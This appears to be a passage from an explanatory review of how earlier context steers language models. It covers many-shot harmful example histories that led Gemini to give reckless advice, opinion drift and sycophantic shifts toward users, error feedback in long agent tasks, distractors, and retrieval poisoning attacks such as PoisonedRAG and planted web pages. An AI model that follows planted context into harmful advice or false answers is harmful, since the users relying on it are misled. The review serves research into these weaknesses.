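|---|---|
| Earlier question-and-answer pairs, with the next reply left open | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0.0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
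| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in that manner | 68.0% |

A request to continue produced no misaligned answers when the documents contained sensible advice of the same length as the harmful text, in both the financial and sports versions. The effect on Gemini therefore required both harmful text and some cue to continue it.

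The cue didn't work equally well from every source. Liu and colleagues also placed the harmful text in a real conversation history, either as assistant messages or as tool output, and asked the model to continue the pattern. Gemini gave misaligned answers about half the time in both cases. Grok 4.1 did so in 35.2 per cent of cases for financial advice in assistant messages, but in only 1.0 per cent when the text came from a tool. The difference for Grok was based on three sets of examples and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If further tests confirm it, role labels can strongly affect how some models respond to earlier text.

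GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a short screening test. The test had 32 answers per condition, so it can't rule out a true rate of several per cent, but it does rule out a rate close to Gemini's. Most of the open-weight models tested refused or became incoherent, even after as many as 128 examples.

More examples didn't always make things worse either. Gemini's rate for financial advice was about 40 per cent after two, four or eight examples, but fell to 27.4 per cent after 16 and 7.8 per cent after 64, as refusals rose. The toy calculation predicts the opposite, possibly because it includes only two characters. A long run of reckless advice may also be evidence that somebody is trying to manipulate the model, which would make a refusal the most likely continuation. But Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples, so the particular examples or the length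 of the prompt could also have caused the decline.

### How views and actions drift

Examples influence a model unusually directly, but most long conversations consist of discussion, reading and search results. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these also change later answers by asking models a question, giving them something else to do, and then asking the question again. A "stated belief" was the model's answer to a question about its position. A "behaviour" was its choice of an action or tool that implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. Both are outputs, and the paper makes no claim about what a model believes internally.

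In debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a risky request. In the persuasion task, one model tried to persuade the other in ten rounds. Two other tasks involved no deliberate persuasion. The model read long political texts in one and researched a political topic itself in the other. The table gives the percentage of cases in which two of the models changed position.

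| Activity | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, actions | Claude Sonnet 4, stated | Claude Sonnet 4, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Stated positions and actions often changed together, but the size of the change in one was a poor predictor of the size of the change in the other. In debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position less than half as often as GPT-5, but changed its choice of action almost as often. Asking Claude about its views would have missed much of this drift. Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, stated positions changed early and then settled, while actions kept changing.

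Reading had the largest effect on Grok 4, which changed its stated position on 27.2 per cent of political questions. Models generally moved towards the politics of the text. Geng and colleagues then hid up to 200 sentences most closely related to each question and found no consistent drop in the effect. Giving the model only those sentences didn't reliably reproduce the effect either. They concluded that the overall slant of the material mattered more than specific facts. However, this follow-up used only six texts and ten questions, and they chose the relevant sentences by similarity of meaning, which isn't the same as relevance to an argument.

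A shift of a few per cent could be chance, because the main results don't include how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question twice. The paired models had also disagreed at the start on the safety questions, which left plenty of room for one of them to shift its answers.

Later studies used newer models and different designs, and their results are mixed. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) sampled 300 five-turn conversations with ten models. The model kept the same verdict throughout in only 31.5 per cent of them. Where the simulated user had an opinion, the model started with a verdict that didn't match it and ended with one that did in 44.0 per cent of conversations. Some of these changes may only show that the model became more willing to answer, because the study also counted changes from refusal or neutrality to agreement.

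Models don't necessarily become more extreme as a conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) had models talk to each other and measured their positions on a five-point scale after every turn. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level. Grok 4.1 stayed more supportive of the topic, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. When models were assigned sides, their positions often became weaker, and a GPT model assigned to oppose the topic became more supportive in some conversations. Drift therefore seems to depend on who the model is talking to and what it would say by default, and conversation length alone predicts it poorly.

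### Why a model's own answers carry weight

A model's own earlier answers influence what it does next, as do the user's messages and outside documents. People's opinions on related questions tend to be consistent, so in most training text a speaker who has just said "yes" to one question is more likely to say "yes" to some related one. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to stay consistent with an answer attributed to it, even if it chose that answer by a narrow margin or an attacker wrote it.

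*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "yes" or a "no" in the model's previous turn and measured how it changed the log-odds of the answer to a second, different question. The conversation contained no request for consistency. Each model represented the earlier answer along one direction in its internal activity, and that direction was largely the same across topics, but its effect on the second answer depended on the model's size and training. The influence is not necessarily a simple pull towards agreement.

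On average, though, earlier answers do seem to pull later ones towards them. *AMEL* (2026) gave 12 models items to judge, either alone or after a run of earlier questions that had mostly received "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The models' verdicts moved towards the more common answer, and the effect was significant in 10 of the 12. The effect was small (0.17 standard deviations) and stronger where a model had been unsure without the history. Five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty, so here too the influence didn't keep adding up as the toy calculation would suggest. A history with a balance of "yes" and "no" answers also made "no" more likely.

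The study distinguishes this from sycophancy because no user had expressed an opinion. When software uses a model to grade a long list of applications or moderate posts in one thread, a borderline item could get a different result because of the items before it.

A stronger test is whether a model drops an answer that new information has made wrong. *DERELAB* (2026) tested this using rules with exceptions, where a sound conclusion may have to change once an exception becomes known. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43.3 per cent of the conversations in which the correct answer had changed. On another type, where the model had to work out which properties pass from a general category to a narrower one, it did so in only 5.1 per cent. GPT-5-mini almost never kept an outdated answer. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, did so in 63.5 per cent of the conversations on the second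 type. A model can therefore reread its earlier answer without sticking to it, and larger models aren't always better at revising their answers.

The effect of earlier text also depends on the kind of question. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how three models' confidence changed over repeated turns. The change was close to zero on factual questions and largest on open-ended ones, where confidence rose in some cases and fell in others. The researchers suggest that a model can check a factual answer against what it learned in training, but has nothing similar to check against when it gives advice on strategy or ethics. The tenant's question is somewhere in between, because it has a correct answer, but that answer is in the lease and not in the model's training.

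*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that came up more than once in 100 conversations. Llama 3.1 sometimes gave different kinds of answer to the same question depending on the conversation around it, generally more often when the conversation stayed on one topic.

These effects can lead a model to base later steps on a single mistake, which causes further errors in long tasks. An attacker can also use them. Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* that a model's own earlier output can put pressure on its later answers.

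### Role-play and instruction following

A sceptic might say that the models in many of these experiments are doing what they were told. A prompt with eight reckless replies and a space for a ninth is in effect a request for another reckless one. A model told to defend one side of a debate has a reason to sound different afterwards. And asking a model whether it would make a certain statement, after dozens of answers in the voice of a narcissist, is close to asking it to role-play.

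Much of the evidence supports this view. Liu and colleagues found that a plain description of a reckless character, with no examples, produced misaligned answers 68.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than documents with a request to continue them. They acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would predict their main result, because a model that continues a text as asked produces harmful output only when the text is harmful. The Bayesian account doesn't really compete with role-play either, since inferring which character a text implies and then continuing as that character is a fair description of role-play.

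The experiments that contain no request are harder for the sceptic to explain. The models in *AMEL* were not told to match their earlier verdicts, and the models that read political texts were not told to adopt the writers' views. The earlier text still influenced them, though mostly less than when there is a cue to continue. This suggests that whatever is in the context has a modest influence on a model, and that the influence is much stronger when the model treats part of the context as a pattern it should follow.

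The stronger effect can be harmful even if it is called "instruction following", because a model can give the same bad advice whether it obeys the wrong part of its context or drifts towards it. The person who asked Gemini about feeling isolated abroad hadn't asked for a reckless adviser. That role came from text already in the context, which in a real product might have come from a saved note, an old transcript or a stranger.

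Because of this objection, however, misaligned answers under these conditions aren't evidence that a model has acquired harmful goals. Liu and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model. They found a direction in its internal activity that distinguished one condition, harmful text with a request to continue, from the others. But pushing the model along that direction didn't increase misaligned answers, and pushing it the opposite way reduced them no more clearly than pushing it in random directions did.

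## Mistakes and clutter that build up without an attacker

An agent on a long task keeps rereading its own text. If that text contains a mistake, the agent can build on it, and the new work then seems to confirm the mistake. Long contexts also fill up with material that is harmless in itself but resembles the passage the model needs. Either problem can spoil an answer without an attacker.

### Error feedback

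Error feedback begins when a model makes a mistake that goes into its history, its list of goals or a summary. Later, the model reads the entry as fact and acts on it, and the record of that action adds more text based on the mistake. This happened within three replies in the tenant's chat, and an agent may take thousands of steps before anyone checks.

*Gemini 2.5* describes the best-known example, in which the developer Joel Zhang set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the Game Boy game Pokémon Blue. A thirsty guard in the game blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea instead, a special item that doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini mixed up the versions, concluded several times that it needed tea to get past, and spent many hours trying to find some.

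Under Zhang's design, such ideas could persist in the goals that Gemini kept in its context. It had a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with further goals for exploration, preparation and team composition. Google attributes the fixations partly to this goal-setting. An impossible search is hard to give up because the item could always be somewhere else. In the worst cases, the summaries also contained false information, so correcting one entry would have left others in place. Gemini then repeated plans that a human player would reject, such as walking in and out of a house to try to get a guard to move. It could also let its whole team faint on purpose, which costs half the player's money but moves the player to the nearest Pokémon Center.

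A second copy of Gemini read the same context every 25 turns, criticised the play and tried to point out hallucinations. Google reports that this critic was also a source of fixations. This is to be expected, since a critic that reads the same false goals and summaries has little independent evidence against them.

A second run used a prompt instructing Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This prevented several of the earlier hallucinations, though it may also have deprived the agent of some useful knowledge. This account covers one agent playing one game, so it shows how error feedback can work but not how common it is.

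### When past errors make new ones likelier

A wrong entry can pass a wrong value to the next step, as the tenant's thirty days did. A history full of mistakes might also make new, unrelated mistakes more likely through in-context learning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) presents a task that separates these two effects.

Researchers gave a model 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one of the words and had to reply with the running total. They scored a turn as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the model had wrongly arrived at 57 and then received a word worth 10, the correct answer was 67.

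Suppose that a model gets each step right with a fixed probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of $t$ faultless steps is $p^t$, and the longest run that it completes without a mistake with probability $s$ is about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. In the main test of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model's chance of a faultless run had fallen below half. That model was Qwen3-32B. Accuracy at individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which a fixed error rate can't explain.

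The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, so length caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

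Larger models handled long histories better, but their own earlier errors still affected them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 were close to perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, and all three got worse as the researchers added errors to it.

Asking a model to check its earlier totals gave mixed results. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the written checks soon filled their context windows and accuracy then dropped sharply. Removing older turns from the context helped more, at least for Gemma3 12B. But this task is unusually well suited to that remedy, because the model needs only the latest total and the next word from the conversation. Removing older turns could work less well for an agent repairing software, which may need something it read 80 steps ago.

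To see whether the effect mattered outside arithmetic, the team examined failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that errors resembling self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks). This is much weaker evidence than the controlled test, because the team looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because the step is still too hard for it.

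### Early guesses in ordinary conversations

People often explain what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 39 per cent drop that Breunig cites. The researchers split each of 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, revealed at most one piece per turn. The team tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations.

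To check whether splitting an instruction lost information or made it harder to understand, the team put all the pieces into a single message. Models scored 95 per cent as well as they did on the original instruction, so the loss came from spreading the pieces over a conversation.

Most of that loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times on a model and compared its best scores (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th percentile). When the instruction arrived in pieces, the best scores fell by 16 per cent on average, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100, so the same model with the same information might succeed or fail depending on how the conversation had gone.

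Early guesses seem to explain part of this. On the coding and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model offered its first full answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when the first answer came in the last fifth. Conversations ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so those with early guesses scored lower despite having more chances to get it right. The comparison wasn't controlled, and the problems that prompt early guesses may also be harder. Working programs written over several turns were also 27 per cent longer than those written from a complete instruction, which suggests that models kept adding to old drafts instead of starting again.

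The team also tried repeating the user's information, with the following average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

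The most useful comparison is between the top and bottom rows. In both, the model's last chance to answer follows a message that contains the whole instruction. In the bottom row, a conversation comes before that message, and it lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 18. Some of the drop may be due to the extra length, but the earlier wrong attempts are the most likely cause.

The problem doesn't affect every long conversation. When models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, scores hardly changed, because new sentences didn't alter the correct translation of the old ones. Scores fell when a later message changed what the whole answer should be. The simulated user always supplied all the necessary information in the end, which made the models' job easier than it often is. But it only revealed the next piece of information, whereas a person might have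 noticed a wrong answer and objected.

### Whether reasoning models and newer models escape

The two papers' results seem to conflict on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. In the split-instruction task, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 36 and 39 per cent of their scores, about as much as the other models.

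The difference between the tasks may account for this. In the running-total task, the user's messages contained everything needed for a correct answer, and Sinha and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models' working didn't refer to their previous answers. The software had also removed the working from earlier turns, so faulty reasoning couldn't carry over. A model asked to write a program from the first fifth of a specification lacks the information it needs, so it has to ask, wait or guess. Replies from o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were a third longer than those from the other models, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model could later confuse with the user's requirements.

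Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step doesn't have the same effect as training it to reason. Gemma3 models prompted this way still became less accurate as errors accumulated. The test is rough, because Sinha and colleagues had to invent the earlier reasoning as well as the earlier answers.

All the models in these two experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages can't be applied to the best models of late 2026. Newer models had mixed results on the related tests described earlier. How often GPT-5.1 kept an outdated answer in *DERELAB* depended heavily on the type of problem, and a history of reckless advice affected Gemini 3.1 Pro but not GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. These tests don't repeat the 2025 experiments, but together they make it unlikely that every recent model is now immune to its own history.

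### What compaction keeps and what it drops

As the tenant's thread showed, compaction can remove either a mistake or the evidence against it. The outcome depends partly on how the software shortens the history.

Cutting off old turns, as in the running-total experiment, is the simplest way to shorten a history. It removes a long run of wrong answers that encourages more of them, but it doesn't correct the latest total. If that total is 10 too high, every later total will also be 10 too high, even if the model adds correctly from then on.

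A written summary carries a further risk, because the model that writes it has already read the mistake. Summaries also tend to keep conclusions, which are short, and drop the evidence for them, which is long. Suppose that each compaction of the tenant's thread keeps the wrong notice period with a probability of 90 per cent and the relevant clause of the lease with a probability of 50 per cent, independently of each other. (These numbers are invented.) After three compactions, the chance that the wrong figure remains and the clause is gone is

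$$0.9^3 \times (1 - 0.5^3) \approx 0.64$$

In this example, repeated compaction removes the wrong figure in 27 per cent of cases. In another 9 per cent, both figures remain, so the model could still notice the conflict. In the other 64 per cent, only the wrong figure remains, which makes the error very hard to detect.

A good summary may not be enough to get rid of an error. The Pokémon agent's software compressed the history on a fixed schedule but also stored a list of goals, so an error left out of a summary could return from that list. Persistent memory creates the same problem over longer periods, and an attacker can exploit it.

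Laban and colleagues suggest a more selective kind of compaction. When a conversation has gone wrong, the user can ask the model to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then paste the result into a new conversation. This keeps the user's requirements and leaves out the model's attempts. The 95 per cent score for instructions in a single message supports the idea, but the researchers had checked those instructions by hand. A model consolidating a conversation that has gone wrong might include one of its own assumptions.

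### Distractors and the length of the context

A context without mistakes can still lead a model to the wrong answer if too much of it resembles the right passage. Such text is called a distractor because it draws the model's attention away from the relevant evidence. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gives the example of a question about the best writing advice someone got from a college classmate, which is answered by a single sentence in a long collection of essays. Sentences about the best advice from a college professor or the classmate's worst advice are distractors, while a paragraph about an unrelated subject is merely irrelevant.

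Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models from the generation of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Distractors did more damage in longer text, and some were consistently more harmful than others. Claude models were more likely to say they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models were more likely to give a confident wrong one.

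Accuracy fell as inputs got longer, even without distractors, and it fell faster when the question and the answer were less similar in meaning. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that models do badly when developers fill the context window instead of searching for the right passages, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests. The results are best treated as a baseline for mid-2025.

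### A ceiling on accuracy

Ghaffari and colleagues give a mathematical account of why similar text does so much harm. They consider one attention step in which a single passage contains the answer and gets a match score of at most $\gamma$. Each of $N$ distractors gets a score drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model turns the scores into shares of attention with the exponential formula described earlier, where a temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly attention favors higher scores. If the passage containing the answer receives less than a share $\rho$ of the attention, the model's accuracy is at most $a_0$, the level it could reach by guessing or from general knowledge.

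One strong distractor can push the evidence below that share by itself. This happens when the distractor's score exceeds

$$b = \gamma + \tau \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

The probability that a given distractor stays below $b$ is $\Phi(t)$, where $t = b/\sigma$ and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $t$. All $N$ distractors stay below it with probability $\Phi(t)^N$. Even if the model always answers correctly in that case, its overall accuracy $A(N)$ can't exceed

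$$A(N) \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi(t)^N, \qquad t = \frac{\gamma + \tau \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{\sigma}$$

The value of $t$ measures how far the evidence stands out from its rivals. If the model needs half of its attention on the evidence ($\rho = 0.5$), the logarithm is zero and $t$ is $\gamma/\sigma$, the evidence margin in standard deviations. If the model needs a smaller share, $t$ is higher.

For a question with four possible answers, $a_0$ is 0.25. The ceiling then depends on $N$ and $t$ as follows.

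| Distractors ($N$) | Ceiling with $t = 3$ | Ceiling with $t = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

With $t = 3$, a single distractor overtakes the evidence only about once in 740 cases, but with 10,000 distractors the model is just guessing. A small increase in the margin makes a large difference. To keep accuracy fixed, the margin has to grow roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is 3.0 standard deviations for 100 distractors, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million. Long contexts are therefore less hopeless than they look in the $t = 3$ column, if training can widen the margin a little.

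The $N$ in the formula is the effective distractor count, which includes only text with a real chance of scoring close to the evidence. If the tenant pastes in a long gardening guide, she adds many words but hardly any effective distractors, whereas ten earlier drafts of her lease, each with a different notice period, may add ten.

The theorem describes a very simple model. Real attention scores aren't independent or normally distributed, and a language model has many layers and heads, so evidence that gets too little attention in one may still get through in another. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on accuracy. It accounts for the strongest rival but not the combined effect of many weak ones, so accuracy could fall well below the bound even if every assumption held.

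Ghaffari and colleagues checked the assumptions on two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. Gemma's scores clearly failed the test for a normal distribution, and with 100 distractors neither model's scores were independent. Llama's highest distractor scores were still close to the theory's predictions, at 93 to 97 per cent of the predicted values. Gemma's were close with 20 and 100 distractors but far off with 50. Gemma answered all 30 of these test questions correctly, so the departures from the theory didn't cause any visible mistakes.

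### Tests with similar and dissimilar text

The team's behavioural tests support the general idea better than they support the formula. In the first test, GPT-4o had to find one fact in a passage of fiction that also contained similar statements with other values. It was right ten times out of ten with 100 surrounding sentences and eight times out of ten with 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was one of the competing values. But accuracy fell by only two answers out of ten, and it then stayed level instead of falling towards chance as the formula would predict.

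Another test kept the length fixed at 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens, and changed what the distractors contained. Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes with unrelated records, or with records about the same fictional world that answered other questions. Its accuracy fell to 89 per cent when all the records shared one template and differed in the character and the value. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 97 per cent. Characters with the same surname as the right one caused fewer errors, perhaps because their first names still differed. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons, so the hardest cases may be missing.

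The most dramatic result came from Gemma-3-4B, which had to report a secret code from a text with 50 distractors. With generic filler it was always right, and in a separate run it stayed right with up to 400 filler sentences. The team then replaced some of the filler with decoys that used the same wording as the true sentence but gave a different number. The last column below, a calculation added for comparison, gives the accuracy of picking at random among the true code and the decoys.

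| Decoys among 50 distractors | Gemma's accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

Ghaffari and colleagues interpret the steep fall as evidence that a few confusable distractors cause most of it. But with only 15 trials per row, Gemma's results are hard to distinguish from random choice. If the sentences differed only in the number, nothing in the text identified the true code, so no reader could have done better than chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about attention, but it does resemble real contexts where an old value and a new one appear side by side with nothing to show which is current.

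The position of the useful document also mattered, at least for this small model. When Gemma-3-4B answered 40 real questions from 20 documents, it got 52.5 per cent right if the useful document came first and between 32.5 and 40 per cent if it came at the other positions tested. Chroma had tried 11 positions in its simpler search task and found no notable difference.

These results and Liu's finding that neutral filler usually did little harm seem to conflict with Chroma's finding that length alone lowers accuracy. Two differences between the tests probably explain this. Gemma's 400 filler sentences came to only about 5,400 tokens, whereas Chroma tested models up to the limits of their context windows. Chroma also used questions whose wording gave little help in finding the answer. Plain filler may start to matter only in very long contexts or when the answer is already hard to find, while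 a close rival to the right answer can do harm in a short context. The 2026 paper by Ghaffari and colleagues covers models no newer than those Chroma tested, so it can't show whether the latest models have overcome either problem.

### The retrieval gate

If similar text does the harm, removing most of it before the model reads should help. A retrieval gate does this by ranking the passages in a long context and passing on only the best $K$. The cost is that the gate may discard something the model needs. Ghaffari and colleagues write $\eta$ for the probability of that and derive a new ceiling:

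$$A(N) \le \eta + a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi(t)^K$$

The formula shows why a small $K$ could help, but it can't measure the harm from lost evidence. It allows for the model answering correctly whenever the gate fails, so a worse gate produces a higher ceiling. With $a_0 = 0.25$, $t = 3$, $K = 16$ and $\eta = 0.21$, the ceiling is 1.19, which rules nothing out. The formula also treats the surviving distractors as typical, but a gate that ranks passages by their similarity to the question is likely to keep the most confusing ones.

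The experiment is more informative. GPT-4.1 answered 100 questions, each of which depended on two paragraphs hidden in a text of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. The model saw either the whole text or only the 16 paragraphs ranked highest by BM25, a standard method that scores paragraphs by the words they share with the question. Answers had to match the reference exactly, apart from details such as capital letters.

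| Length in tokens | Correct with everything | Correct with 16 paragraphs | Gate kept both needed paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 66% | 64% | 94% |
| 32,000 | 65% | 65% | 92% |
| 128,000 | 59% | 64% | 86% |
| 256,000 | 59% | 58% | 82% |
| 512,000 | 57% | 59% | 79% |

Up to 32,000 tokens, the extra paragraphs did no measurable harm and the gate brought no benefit. Beyond that, accuracy with the full text fell, but the gate also lost more of the evidence, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the 79 questions for which the gate kept both evidence paragraphs at 512,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 got 71 per cent right with the gate and 59 per cent without it. The evidence was present either way, so the difference suggests that the other paragraphs lowered accuracy.

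The researchers then let the gate pass more paragraphs as the context grew. At 512,000 tokens, they raised $K$ from 16 to 192, which still cut the prompt to about 25,000 tokens. The gate now kept both paragraphs for 93 per cent of questions, and accuracy rose to 64 per cent, 7 points above the result with the full text (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 14 points). At 128,000 tokens, raising $K$ from 16 to 64 also kept more of the evidence, but accuracy fell from 64 to 62 per cent. That is a difference of two questions, so the best $K$ at that length remains uncertain.

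## False or slanted material that gives no orders

A passage can change a model's answer without giving it any instructions. This can happen by accident, as with the near-duplicates that act as distractors, or because an attacker puts a false figure, a fake review or a renamed variable where software will fetch it. The model then uses the planted material like any other information.

### How a planted passage reaches the answer

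Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant which bank account to use for paying a supplier. The software turns the question into a vector and compares it with the vectors of all the passages in the company's files. It pastes the closest matches, perhaps five, into the context window, and the model uses them to answer. An attacker who has slipped a false record into the files succeeds only if the search selects that record and the model relies on it over the other passages and anything it learned in training.

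Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, gave an early formal statement of these requirements. For a question $Q$, the search scores each text $T$ by

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ turn the question and the text into vectors. Write $\mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ for the $k$ highest-scoring texts from the original database $\mathcal{D}$ and the planted texts $\Gamma$. A planted text $P$ must satisfy

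$$P \in \mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{LLM}(Q;\{P\}) = R$$

where $R$ is the answer the attacker wants. The left-hand side is the retrieval condition, and the right-hand side is the generation condition. They can conflict, because a text that merely repeats the question is easy to find but doesn't support any answer.

In the main test, the attacker couldn't read the database or query the model. The attacker planted five texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million texts, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97 per cent of the target questions on one benchmark. A later attack, described in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needed only one text per question.

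The generation condition tests the planted text alone, where it succeeds more easily than it would alongside correct passages. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reused the PoisonedRAG texts on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with five passages in the context. When one of the five was planted, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies, but a judge model classified only 35 replies as endorsing it. The others mentioned it, sometimes to reject it, or were unclear. Searching replies for the attacker's answer can therefore overstate an attack's success rate. When all five passages were planted, the answer appeared in 96 replies.

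A planted text can also be harmless alone but cause harm when combined with true ones. If a company's rules say to pay the supplier's parent company, a false note about who owns the supplier could redirect the money without mentioning a bank account. Dahal and Xiong built a test for such cases, which don't meet the generation condition as Zou and colleagues stated it.

### Getting selected

Real search systems are harder to fool than the formula suggests. They usually cut documents into chunks before indexing them, and many use a reranker, a model that reads each candidate chunk with the question and keeps the best chunks. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question remained in its best chunk. For PoisonedRAG with a chunk size of 128, the median was 32 per cent. Rerankers kept chunks reliably only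 when more than about 70 per cent remained, and none of the 100 documents reached that level.

The result may not apply to the original attack. Zou and colleagues described their texts as short, with a few of them totalling hundreds of tokens, so many should fit inside one chunk. Splitting documents into chunks also gave little protection against documents that Nie and colleagues designed to stay relevant when cut up. At the same chunk size, 93 per cent of these stayed above the threshold.

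On the open web, an attacker can post false material without access to a private database. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, collected the top ten results for 225 shopping questions, mostly in Chinese. At least 52 per cent of the pages ranked first came from forums, blogs and other sites where any account holder can post. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search-augmented models often answer from the snippets in the search results without opening the pages.

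Retrieving a planted page can do harm even if the model ignores it, because the context has room for only a limited number of passages. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a page resembling the question can push out legitimate evidence.

### Against what the model learned in training

Researchers call a clash between the context and a model's trained knowledge a context-memory conflict, and a clash between two passages in the context an inter-context conflict (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026). In a context-memory conflict, the model usually follows the context. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. Even for the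 most famous third of the subjects, each model did so 98.7 per cent of the time.

In these results, the false sentence didn't always replace a correct answer, since without it GPT-5.5 was right on 62 per cent of the questions and Claude on 52 per cent. A lone statement followed by a question about it also looks like a reading exercise, so a model may reasonably answer from the statement.

The models resisted more when they had already answered from their own knowledge and the false sentence came in the next message. In that setup, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6 per cent of obscure subjects and 71.0 per cent of famous ones. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6 per cent for famous subjects, but its results table gives that figure for obscure ones.) The added resistance fits the earlier evidence that a model's replies influence its later ones.

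The instructions given to the models had the largest effect. On a subset of 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence in 6 per cent of cases and Claude in 8 per cent, but DeepSeek V3 still did in 71 per cent. The instruction is of limited use in practice, since people add search to a model to get facts that it doesn't know, such as a supplier's bank account details.

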